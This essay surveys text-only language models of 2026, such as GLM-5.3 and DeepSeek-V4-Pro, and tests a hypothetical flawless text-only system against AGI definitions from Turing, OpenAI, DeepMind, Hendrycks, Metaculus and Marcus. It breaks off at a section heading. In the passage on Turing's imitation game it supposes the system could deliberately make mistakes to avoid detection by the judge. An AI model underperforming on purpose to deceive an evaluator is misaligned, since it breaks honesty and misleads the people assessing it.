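# Text-Only Language Models and What Generality Requires of Input and Output

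## What "text-only" means and why it matters to claims of general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad, human-level cognitive ability, though some definitions require far more than others. The usual candidates are large language models, which are programs trained on enormous quantities of text to compute how a given piece of text is likely to continue. For several years the best-known models were text-only, meaning that they took only text as input and produced only text as output. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether a system that interacts with the world only through text could be generally intelligent.

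Some researchers, including Chen and colleagues in a comment in *Nature*, hold that current language models already have general intelligence. Critics object that a system without sight, hearing, touch or movement can't do enough of what people do to be called "general". Defenders reply that blind, deaf or paralysed people are no less generally intelligent than others, so no particular sense can be required. The critics answer that those people have other senses to draw on, and that extending a text model to other senses is speculative.

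Writers use "text-only" to describe a model's training data, the channel through which people use the model, or a text model within a larger system. The objection may therefore apply to a claim that AGI has arrived, such as those made in September 2026, under one of these meanings but not another.

### Tokens and modalities

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. "Unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able". SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* gives the size of this list as 129,280 entries for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model turns each number into a vector (a long row of numbers), passes the vectors through many layers of arithmetic in which later positions draw on earlier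 ones, and calculates how likely each token in the list is to come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this for every token in the reply.

Written out, the model assigns to a text of tokens x₁, …, xₙ the probability

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

and training consists of adjusting the model's parameters, its internal numbers, so that real text gets a higher probability. Nobody has to label anything, because the next token in the document is itself the right answer. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, call this kind of training self-supervised and put the task in plain words: "predict the next word given the previous words".

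This arithmetic is not specific to language. Bommasani and colleagues had already noted similar methods for images, speech, tables, protein sequences and organic molecules, all built on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The network takes a sequence of vectors as input. For a picture, these usually come from a component called a vision encoder, which divides the picture into small squares and computes a vector for each. The model then processes these vectors alongside those that come from words.

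A modality is a kind of signal that a system takes in or puts out, such as text, images, sound, touch or movement. A signal's modality depends on its form and has little to do with its subject. Computer code, a table of temperatures and the moves of a chess game are all text if they arrive as characters, whereas a photograph of a printed page is an image even if the page contains only words. A model's input and output modalities can differ. Many models that accept images reply only in text, but they still count as multimodal because they take in a modality besides text.

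### Three meanings of "text-only"

A text-trained model is one trained only on text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, the August 2026 revision of the model just mentioned, appears to be an example. NVIDIA's model card (the data sheet that accompanies a model), *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, lists text as the modality of the training data and gives the quantity as more than 10 trillion tokens. This evidence is second-hand, since NVIDIA did not train the model, and the card marks the method of data collection as undisclosed. But it is consistent with DeepSeek's own card for the V4 series (DeepSeek, 2026), which describes public internet data, licensed data and question-and-answer pairs, and does not mention pictures or sound.

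A text-interface system receives and produces only text when people use it, whatever went into its training. Z.ai, another Chinese company, states in its documentation page *GLM-5.3* that the model "currently supports text-only inputs". For *GLM-5.2*, which shares the same base model, the company lists text as both input and output. Neither statement establishes whether the training data included pictures.

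GLM-5.3 also shows how a text model can work within a larger system that has tools. The model can write text in an agreed format that names a tool and the values to pass to it. The software around the model, known as the harness, then runs the tool and returns the result as text. The model card *GLM-5.3* (GLM-5-Team, 2026) reports testing the model this way on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's command line. The team used Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming, gave each task its own isolated environment, and allowed up to 600 turns and ten hours. The harness ran programs and changed files in those environments, while the model itself only received and produced tokens.

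The tools can also handle data other than text. DeepSeek offers speech recognition and speech synthesis as separate services, as OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* (2026) describes. A developer can use speech recognition to transcribe input for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and speech synthesis to read its output aloud. The model is still trained on text and receives only a transcript, but the system is no longer text-only.

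The reverse case is just as easy to build. Z.ai's smaller GLM-5.3-Flash was trained on text, images and video, according to NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3-Flash*. If it were put behind a chat window that passes on only typed words, the system would have a text-only interface even though its model was not trained only on text.

What an experiment can prove depends on the sense in which its model is text-only. Testing how much a model can learn about the visible world from words alone requires a model trained only on text. A good answer about colours from GLM-5.3-Flash would not answer this question, even if the experimenter showed it no pictures, because the knowledge might have come from pictures in training. Either model could be used to test whether a typed channel can carry enough information for some job. A high score from a model in a harness is evidence about the model and its tools together. Critics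 who say that a text-only system "cannot act" are often thinking of the bare model, while defenders point to the model with a command line attached.

### From Turing's teleprinter to image and sound input

The typed interface is older than any language model. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (*Mind*, 1950), Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator questions a person and a machine in another room and tries to work out which is which. Turing wanted the answers typed, ideally over a teleprinter (a device that sends typed text along a wire), so that tone of voice would not help the interrogator.

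Turing also had a broader reason for using text, which was that it drew "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". He saw no sense in penalising a machine for doing badly in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He thought that questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour an examiner wanted to include. Text was meant to make the comparison fair by excluding what he considered irrelevant. The later objection about missing senses amounts to saying that text also excludes something relevant.

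Turing proposed the teleprinter for testing a machine, not as a method for building one. Near the end of "Computing Machinery and Intelligence," he described two ways to begin building it. One was to start with an abstract activity such as chess. The other was to give the machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English as one teaches a child. He did not claim to know which was right and recommended trying both.

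For a long time after that, typed conversation with a machine was mainly a test or a novelty. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, made it a practical way to use one system for many jobs. The model had 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. Bommasani and colleagues recount that users could adapt it to a new task by describing the task in the prompt, an ability its developers had neither trained for nor anticipated. People could now get translations, summaries and simple programs from the same text box, so a general system that handled only text was no longer hypothetical. The models that people talked to remained text-only, although multimodal models existed by 2021. Bommasani and colleagues thought multimodal models were a natural fit for fields such as medicine, which use both scans and written notes.

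This began to change in 2023. OpenAI announced GPT-4 that March as a model that accepts images as well as text, but most people could use it only through text until OpenAI opened image input to ChatGPT users broadly in the autumn. ChatGPT gained spoken conversation at about the same time, using the relay already described, in which one program transcribed the user's speech, the language model answered the transcript, and another program read the answer aloud. The transcription lost the user's tone of voice, which Turing had wanted to keep out of his test. Google presented Gemini in December 2023 as a family of models trained on text, images, sound and video together, and in May 2024 OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, which processes audio directly.

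### Which models of 2026 accept only text

Two strong models released in 2026, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, are text-only in use, according to their developers. DeepSeek's card for the V4 series, which came out on April 24, lists "Text" as the modality of both V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. SemiAnalysis also lists V4-Pro's input and output as text, and notes that a separate, experimental version of V4-Flash accepted images.

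Neither model is outdated. In the GLM-5-Team's comparison, which includes results from mid-August, GLM-5.3 scored 1769 on GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional work tasks run by the firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1743 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1730. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, GLM-5.3 scored 66.9, close behind those two models' 69.7 and 72.7. It was far behind on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting security flaws, where it scored 54.4 according to Z.ai's documentation, compared with 78.0 for Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, and 76.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai chose which tests and rivals to show, and newer models have appeared since. Still, GLM-5.3 was at or near the front in professional work and software engineering even though it takes only text as input.

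DeepSeek describes V4 as "a general-purpose AI model", which is a weaker claim than calling it AGI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) uses "general-purpose AI" for systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A system with a text interface can meet that description without matching the breadth of human cognition.

Both developers have since moved on to models that accept images. *智谱上线GLM-5系列首个原生多模态模型* (吕, 2026) reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash, the first natively multimodal model in its GLM-5 series, on August 26. "Natively" normally means that the developer trained the model on several kinds of data from an early stage instead of adding a vision component to a finished text model. DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash on September 10 with "native visual understanding", and OhmyNews reports that its vision encoder was part of the model from pretraining, the first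 and longest phase of training. In November, Alibaba released Qwen4-Max, which also has native visual input, according to ITHome's *2.4 万亿参数阿里通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线*.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, the successor to GLM-5.3, on November 23. Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026) mentions image understanding among the model's abilities, and ITHome's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* lists images, video, files and text as the model's inputs.

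| Model | Input | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Text | Weights public; DeepSeek is phasing it out of its own service |
| GLM-5.3 | Text | Weights public; GLM-5.4 has succeeded it |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Text, images, video | Weights public |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Text, images | Weights public |
| Qwen4-Max | Text, images, video | Available through Alibaba's services |
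| GLM-5.4 | Text, images, video | Available through Z.ai's services; weights to follow after safety work |

The most capable models come from companies that do not publish their weights. The October revision of V4.1-Flash scored 45 on Artificial Analysis's general index, second among large open-weight models, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, according to *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* in Tom's Hardware. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added image input to their main product lines in 2023 and 2024, and their flagships of late 2026 very likely still have it.

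So the question does concern existing systems, but no longer the newest ones. DeepSeek announced that from September 14 it would send every request for V4-Pro on its own service to V4.1-Flash until V4.1-Pro is ready, so a customer who requests the text-only model by name gets a multimodal one. 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) reported in November that DeepSeek had begun limited tests of V4.1-Pro. It based this on one developer's private test of 50 tasks, in which the current "V4 Pro" passed 32 and the August revision had passed 24. That is thin evidence for a new model, and the rerouting might explain the jump just as well.

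The text-only versions are still available outside DeepSeek's service. DeepSeek released V4-Pro's weights under the permissive MIT licence, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model unchanged. Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, has reported about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a single month.

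## What definitions of AGI demand of senses and actions

Whether any text-only system could count as AGI depends on the definition. To make the definitions easier to compare, this section applies each one to the same hypothetical system, which makes no mistakes on any task that a person can set and answer in text. It drafts contracts, proves theorems, repairs large programs and types commands into a computer. It can't take in pictures or sounds, and it can't draw, speak or move anything. If a task normally comes with a picture, the system doesn't get a written description instead, because whoever wrote the description would be doing part of the task for it.

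Nobody has built this system, and GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fall far short of it. The system is useful to imagine because it sets aside the most common complaint about language models, their unreliability, and leaves only the complaint about senses and actions.

### "Levels of AGI" and non-physical tasks

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) reviewed nine earlier accounts of AGI in *Position* and proposed a grid called "Levels of AGI", which rates systems by performance and generality. An "Emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the skill in question. The higher levels require the 90th percentile, the 99th, and finally performance that no human can match. A system is general if it can handle a "wide range of non-physical tasks", including learning new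 skills. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" best fits most earlier definitions.

Morris and colleagues' definition of AGI covers only "non-physical" tasks, so it doesn't require a body. They hold that physical ability makes a system more general but shouldn't be a prerequisite for AGI. They allow that a system might need a body to learn some things about the world, in which case a body would be part of the route to AGI even though the definition doesn't require one.

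Telling from a photograph whether a dog is asleep is not a physical task in any useful sense, and the imagined text-only system can't do it. Morris and colleagues offer two rules that give opposite answers on whether this disqualifies the system. They write that to show a system is not an AGI at a given level, one only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. The imagined system fails by this rule. But they also say that a system needs to reach the level on most cognitive tasks, not all, since individual people are uneven too and still generally intelligent, so the imagined system could qualify without being able to see.

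Morris and colleagues don't fix the share of tasks that a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high but probably below 100%. Whether the imagined text-only system passes depends on that share. If a fraction f of the test needs something besides text, and the pass mark is p, the system passes only if 1 − f ≥ p. With a pass mark of 90%, which they mention only as an example, it fails if more than a tenth of the tasks involve pictures or sound.

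"Levels of AGI" suggests the lenient reading by placing Llama 2, a text-only model from Meta, in its "general" column as an Emerging AGI, alongside ChatGPT. Lack of vision alone therefore can't make a system narrow under this classification. A flawless text-only system would also be general, and its level would depend on how many visual and auditory tasks the final test contained.

### Definitions by economic value

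OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't mention senses or a body, but much paid work is physical, such as lifting, driving, cooking, nursing and building. The imagined text-only system meets the definition only if text-based work makes up more than half of all economically valuable work.

Text-only work almost certainly makes up less than half of paid work. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of jobs in the United States entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. Both figures overstate the share of text-only work, because many people who work from home also look at drawings, charts and each other's faces. Counting tasks instead of whole jobs would raise the share, since nurses and builders also write reports,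 but a text-only system would still need to do most of the tasks.

OpenAI may have meant something narrower. Morris and colleagues point out that the company closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests to them that it didn't intend to include physical work. But OpenAI began building a robotics team again in 2024, which weakens that inference. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did use a narrower standard in the spring of 2026. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he said the company was "70 to 80% there" and described the goal as an AI that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. That excludes bricklaying but includes editing photographs and checking the layout of a slide, so the imagined system wouldn't fully meet even this standard.

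An older definition is stricter than OpenAI's. Mark Gubrud introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology. His definition requires systems to be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence, which allows far fewer exceptions than OpenAI's "most". Inspecting a weld or watching a radar screen needs human intelligence, and the imagined text-only system can do neither.

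Some definitions require only that a system make money, and these are the easiest to meet. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing for what he called "artificial capable intelligence" by giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn this into $1 million within several months. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, told the interviewer Lex Fridman earlier in 2026 that AGI had already been achieved. His standard was an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars before it fades away. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered a threshold of $100 billion in profit. A system that writes flawless software could meet any of these standards without seeing or hearing anything. But narrow products also make money. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the iPhone, which earns billions and isn't generally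 intelligent.

### Modalities as one dimension of five

The people most willing to call language models AGI did give senses a place in their account. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, argued in 2023 that the leading models of the time were general in five ways:

- They covered any topic that people had written about online.
- They performed many kinds of task, from translation to customer support.
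- They worked in several modalities.
- They conversed in dozens of languages.
- They could learn a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that the most popular models handled images and text, that some handled audio and video, and that some were connected to robots. They added that such models could "in principle" handle any known sensory or motor modality, given a suitable tokenizer for each kind of signal.

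The imagined system scores perfectly on four of the five dimensions. Its score on modalities depends on what "in principle" means. The system has only one modality if the dimension measures what it can take in today, but it might score as well as any other system if the dimension measures what engineers could connect to the same kind of model. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig don't say which they mean, though they have less need to than most because they treat general intelligence as a scorecard rather than a single yes or no.

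They do distinguish between narrow and general systems, though, and by that distinction the imagined system is general. They write that the leading models stand out for their competence at "pretty much any information task" that humans can do, that "can be posed and answered using natural language", and that has measurable performance. This description leaves out tasks that can't be posed in language, and the imagined system fits it almost word for word.

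Critics thought that this list was too short and that the models failed it anyway. In a reply titled *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis accused Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of moving the goalposts. Marcus had earlier defined AGI as flexible and general intelligence, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's. Most of their examples against the 2023 models involved text, such as five-digit multiplication, the rules of chess and invented facts in biographies. The imagined system makes none of these mistakes, so most of their case doesn't apply to it. Their objection that the models couldn't drive a car as well as an average adult still does.

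A similar exchange followed in 2026. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied to Chen and colleagues, who define general intelligence by its clearest cases. The reply's main criticism was again about reliability in unfamiliar situations, and missing senses played little part.

### The highest text-only score under Hendrycks and colleagues

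Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition of AGI that assigns points to each sense. By their definition, an AGI at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill at each. To measure this, they adapted the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. They chose ten broad abilities, gave each 10 points, and divided the points among specific tasks. A system that scores all 100 points is an AGI.

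Two of the ten domains are visual processing and auditory processing. The imagined system scores zero in both, so its maximum is 80. It also loses points in domains that don't sound sensory, such as working memory, the ability to hold and change information in active attention. Of the 10 points for working memory, 2 are for text, 2 for sound, 4 for images and video, and 2 for links between modalities. The system can earn only the 2 points for text, so its maximum falls to 72.

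Reasoning costs it more. Hendrycks and colleagues test induction, the ability to find the rule behind a pattern, with Raven's matrices, which are grids of shapes with one piece missing. They give 2 points for doing this from a verbal description and 2 for doing it from the picture. Losing the visual half leaves 70. Six other tasks, at 1 point each, also need something besides text:

- recognising famous faces and songs, as part of popular culture
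- recalling the plot of a film two days after watching it
- redrawing a design from memory
- naming objects quickly as they appear on a screen
- sketching as many different figures as possible in a minute
- moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately

That leaves 64 points, of which 2 are doubtful. Those 2 are for "cross-modal association", which mostly means remembering the name that goes with a face or voice, although one example pairs names with written facts about imaginary people. A strict marker would withhold them, leaving 62. A lenient one might add back a point for diagrams that the system draws by writing code. A perfect text-only system would therefore score about 62 to 64 out of 100.

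| Domain (10 points each) | Highest text-only score | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 6 to 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 0 | 6 |
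| Speed | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 62 to 64 | 27 | 57 |

The columns for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) are Hendrycks and colleagues' own results. They gave GPT-4 no points for images or sound, so its score of 27 is effectively that of a text-only system, and it is less than half the maximum such a system could reach. GPT-5 could see and hear to some extent but still scored below that maximum.

GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, and 16 of the 43 points it missed were in vision, hearing and the non-textual parts of working memory. Full marks in those areas would have raised its score to 73, still well short of AGI by this standard. Its largest single gap was long-term memory storage, where it scored zero because it retained nothing from one session to the next.

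The framework doesn't require a body. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and motor skill because they want to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors", and they let the system use a virtual mouse instead of a hand. But this principle doesn't explain why keeping a musical beat and speaking in a natural voice count as abilities of the mind while recognising an object by touch doesn't. They also didn't have to limit the senses to two under the theory they started from, since psychologists working within it have proposed tentative categories for touch and movement.

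Hendrycks and colleagues themselves raise a different objection to adding up the domains, which is that a total can hide a complete failure in something essential. A system that scored 90 overall but zero on memory storage, for example, would have a kind of amnesia. They also compare intelligence to an engine that is only as good as its weakest part, whereas a simple sum lets high scores offset low ones. They recommend publishing a system's full profile alongside its total.

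The overall score depends heavily on how the domain scores are combined. Let s₁, …, s₁₀ be the ten domain scores. Hendrycks and colleagues' total is s₁ + … + s₁₀, so a strong domain can make up for a weak one. With the geometric mean, (s₁ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10), it can't make up for a zero, because one zero makes the whole product zero. The imagined system would drop from 64 to 0 for its missing sight and hearing, and GPT-5 would also drop to 0 for its missing memory. Anyone who accepts the first result has to accept the second, and the method then gives a very capable system the same score as a useless one. The profile of ten separate scores is more informative than either average. For the imagined system, it shows perfect or near-perfect scores in seven domains, almost nothing in one and nothing in two.

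Google DeepMind has also moved towards a profile. According to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), the company now combines its levels with tests of ten cognitive dimensions. Perception is one of them, so the imagined system would have a visible gap there. As with the original levels, whether the gap disqualifies the system depends on how much unevenness DeepMind will accept.

### Definitions by test battery

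Some researchers and forecasters define AGI by listing tasks rather than in abstract terms. Metaculus, a forecasting site, has two long-running questions about the arrival of AGI, and both include precise sensory requirements. The first question, on "weakly general" AI, requires a single system to meet four conditions. Two involve only text. The system must pass a typed Turing test and work out what pronouns refer to in a set of sentences. The third is to score at the 75th percentile or better on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working only from images of the exam pages. The fourth is to learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from visual input alone and explore all 24 of its rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

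The imagined system fails the last two conditions. It could answer every SAT question if somebody typed the exam out, but it fails that condition because of the form in which it is given the exam.

The second Metaculus question requires much more. Its Turing test lasts two hours, and the participants may send images and audio files as well as text. The system must also be able to assemble a detailed model car, a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4 or equivalent, when given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions. The other two conditions test expert knowledge and programming through text. The imagined system would again pass two of the four conditions, and Metaculus again requires all four.

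The imagined text-only system does better on Gary Marcus's lists, which is surprising given how firmly he rejects the claim that language models are AGI. In 2022 he proposed five tasks for an AI: understanding a film, understanding a novel, working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. The imagined system can do three of these. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* links to a forecast on whether "more than two" of Marcus's proposed achievements will happen before 2030, so three would be enough.

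The longer list comes from a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks and a panel of judges. If AI can perform eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. The tasks are:

1. following a new film and answering questions about it
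2. doing the same for a new novel
3. writing accurate short biographies and obituaries
4. learning almost any new video game within hours
5. writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code
7. writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
8. writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar
9. making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
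10. turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Only the film and the video game need sight. The imagined system can do the other eight tasks, which is exactly the number required. If the judges decided that a Nobel-level discovery had to include laboratory work, the system could do only seven and would fail. Marcus and Brundage drew their tasks partly from a list meant to match leading humans, so the bet requires far more than ordinary ability in writing and science, but it requires less in perception because a system can skip both tasks that involve it.

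In 2010, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test with no such allowance. A machine must enter an ordinary house it has never seen, find the coffee machine, the coffee and a mug, and make a cup of coffee. Most adults could do this easily, but the imagined system couldn't even attempt it. Morris and colleagues note that Marcus's kitchen task is a variant of this test and that both require a robot, which most definitions of AGI do not.

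By contrast, Turing's imitation game uses typed questions and answers, so the imagined system would not be at a disadvantage for having no senses. Its perfect arithmetic might make a judge suspicious, but it could make a few mistakes on purpose.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At the launch, Brockman called it reasonable to believe the AGI era had begun and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Bauschard, 2026, *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*). He also said he personally thought AGI was here, though OpenAI made no official declaration. On September 6, Huang went further and wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". His post also mentioned the more than 100,000 Nvidia systems used to train the model (Diario TI, *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*).

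Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less definite. According to 吴, he had shortly before called AGI an extremely vague term and come close to dismissing it as marketing.

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, responded on September 10 with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, so there is no stated standard for the imagined system to pass or fail. The society therefore collected the tests that researchers had proposed over the years and compared Astra's published results against them.

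The results were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a desktop computer. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test resembling ordinary office processes. On the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, it scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. The organisation behind ARC-AGI-3 said neither score was proof of AGI.

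AGI Society had no results for Astra on some tests. For Turing's game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also listed established tests for domains outside text, including video games, robot control, automated laboratory science and driving. It warned against crediting one system with what another has done. OpenAI had announced a proposed proof of a famous problem about fluid flow in the same week, but a different, unreleased model produced it and Astra only helped to check it.

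A company that owns a text-only language model, a speech recogniser and a robot has shown language, hearing and movement only in separate systems. Metaculus excludes such collections by asking for a single unified system.

Diario TI reports that Marcus estimated Astra met one or two of the ten criteria from his bet. Eight of the criteria need only text, so missing senses can explain at most two of the failures. Astra also isn't text-only, since it can operate desktop software. An objection to text-only AGI therefore doesn't count against the September claims, although an objection based on touch or movement might.

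### How the imagined system fares under each definition

In the table, "actions" means any output besides written text.

| Definition or test | Senses required | Actions required | Verdict, and what decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | None named, but many non-physical tasks need sight or hearing | None physical | Probably passes; depends on the share of tasks that counts as "most" |
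| OpenAI's charter | Those that most paid work needs | Those that most paid work needs | Fails on "most economically valuable work" |
| Gubrud's 1997 definition | Those that industry and the military need | Those that industry and the military need | Fails on "essentially any phase" |
| Profit thresholds (Suleyman, Huang, OpenAI and Microsoft) | None | None | Can pass; only the money counts |
| Five dimensions (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | One dimension of five | Part of the same dimension | Passes on tasks "posed and answered using natural language"; weak on modalities |
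| Ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Sight and hearing | Speech, drawing, a virtual pointer | Fails with 62 to 64 points; AGI needs 100 |
| DeepMind's ten dimensions | Perception is one of the ten | No body | Open; depends on how large a gap is acceptable |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | Sight | Game controls | Fails on exam images and *Montezuma's Revenge* |
| Metaculus, general AI | Sight and hearing | Robotic assembly | Fails on the mixed-media Turing test and the model car |
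| Marcus's five tasks | Sight for two tasks | Cooking | Does three; passes if "more than two" is enough |
| Ten-task bet (Marcus and Brundage) | Sight for two tasks | Game controls for one task | Passes with exactly the eight required |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Sight, and in practice touch | Moving through a house, handling objects | Fails at the first step |
| Turing's imitation game | None | None | Passes; the exchange is typed |
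| Brockman's and Huang's September claims | None stated | None stated | No verdict; neither gave a definition |

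## The argument from human sensory limits

Some of the definitions that exclude the imagined text-only system would also exclude blind people. A blind adult could earn at most 84 of the 100 points in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework, because the other 16 go to visual processing, holding images in mind, and solving picture puzzles. The same adult would fail Metaculus's test for "weakly general" AI, which requires learning a video game by sight. Nobody takes this as evidence that blind people lack general intelligence. Defenders of language models conclude that general intelligence can't require sight, and they make the same argument about the other senses and movement.

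### Two versions of the argument

One version starts from individual people:

1. Some people who are blind, deaf, deafblind or paralysed are generally intelligent.
2. Each of them lacks a sense or a power of movement that most people have.
3. If a generally intelligent being lacks some capacity, general intelligence doesn't require that capacity.
4. So general intelligence doesn't require sight, hearing or ordinary movement.
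5. A text-only system lacks only capacities of this kind.
6. So its missing senses and movement don't prevent it from being generally intelligent.

The other version starts from the human species:

1. Human beings are generally intelligent.
2. No human being sees ultraviolet light, as bees do, or controls eight arms independently, as an octopus does.
3. So general intelligence doesn't require every sense and every kind of movement found in nature.
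4. Demanding human senses of a machine is as arbitrary as demanding an octopus's arms of a human.
5. So a machine without human senses can still be generally intelligent.

The argument's premises about people are well supported. Blind and deaf people work as judges, mathematicians and novelists, and psychologists can measure their abilities with tests that avoid the missing sense. The claim about ultraviolet needs a small correction, which doesn't affect the argument. Ultraviolet is blocked mainly by the lens of the eye, so people who have lost a lens can see some of it. The doubtful parts are the inference from people who lack a sense or two to a system that has only text, and the comparison between human senses and an octopus's arms.

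### The case made in *Nature*

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) uses both versions. It starts with an informal definition of general intelligence as "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". It then refines this to require enough breadth (ability in many domains) and enough depth (strong performance within them), using clear cases such as human beings to settle how much is enough. Erika Johnson, writing for the four researchers' university, reports that they think general intelligence does not require perfection, universal mastery, a human way of thinking, or superhuman ability.

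Chen and colleagues point out that no individual can do every cognitive task. A great physicist may be a poor number theorist. The whole species has gaps too, since humans can't see ultraviolet light or do everything an octopus can. They argue that if such gaps don't count against humans, similar gaps shouldn't count against machines.

They respond separately to the objection "They understand only words", arguing that language is "humanity's most powerful tool for compressing and capturing knowledge about reality". On that view, a model that learns from text would be learning about rivers and courtrooms as well as the words for them.

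Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, agrees that language compresses but thinks the knowledge remains with the people who use it. A reader has to unpack the words, and can do so even when the writer knew very little. Salvaggio points out that he could brief somebody on astrophysics without having mastered it, and that a listener who didn't know the subject might be impressed.

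Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law, gave a more specific example in the discussion under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*. He reported that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. He attributed this to judges sometimes deciding for political or economic reasons that they leave out of their written opinions, so a model trained on the opinions has no access to the real reasons. Another participant replied that this would make the model ignorant, not unintelligent. That reply seems right, though incomplete. The missing information also isn't sensory, so a sighted student who had read only the opinions would lack it too. Leiter and other legal scholars have also written at length about judges' unstated reasons, so text does contain at least a general warning about them.

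To the objection "They don't have bodies", Chen and colleagues reply that people apply this requirement only to AI, out of "anthropocentric bias". They offer several cases in which, they think, people would readily see intelligence without a working body:

- a disembodied alien that communicates by radio
- a brain kept alive in a vat
- an entity that answers any question accurately but never moves
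- the physicist Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world "almost entirely through text and synthesized speech"

They conclude that "motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence".

### Judging a mind by its answers

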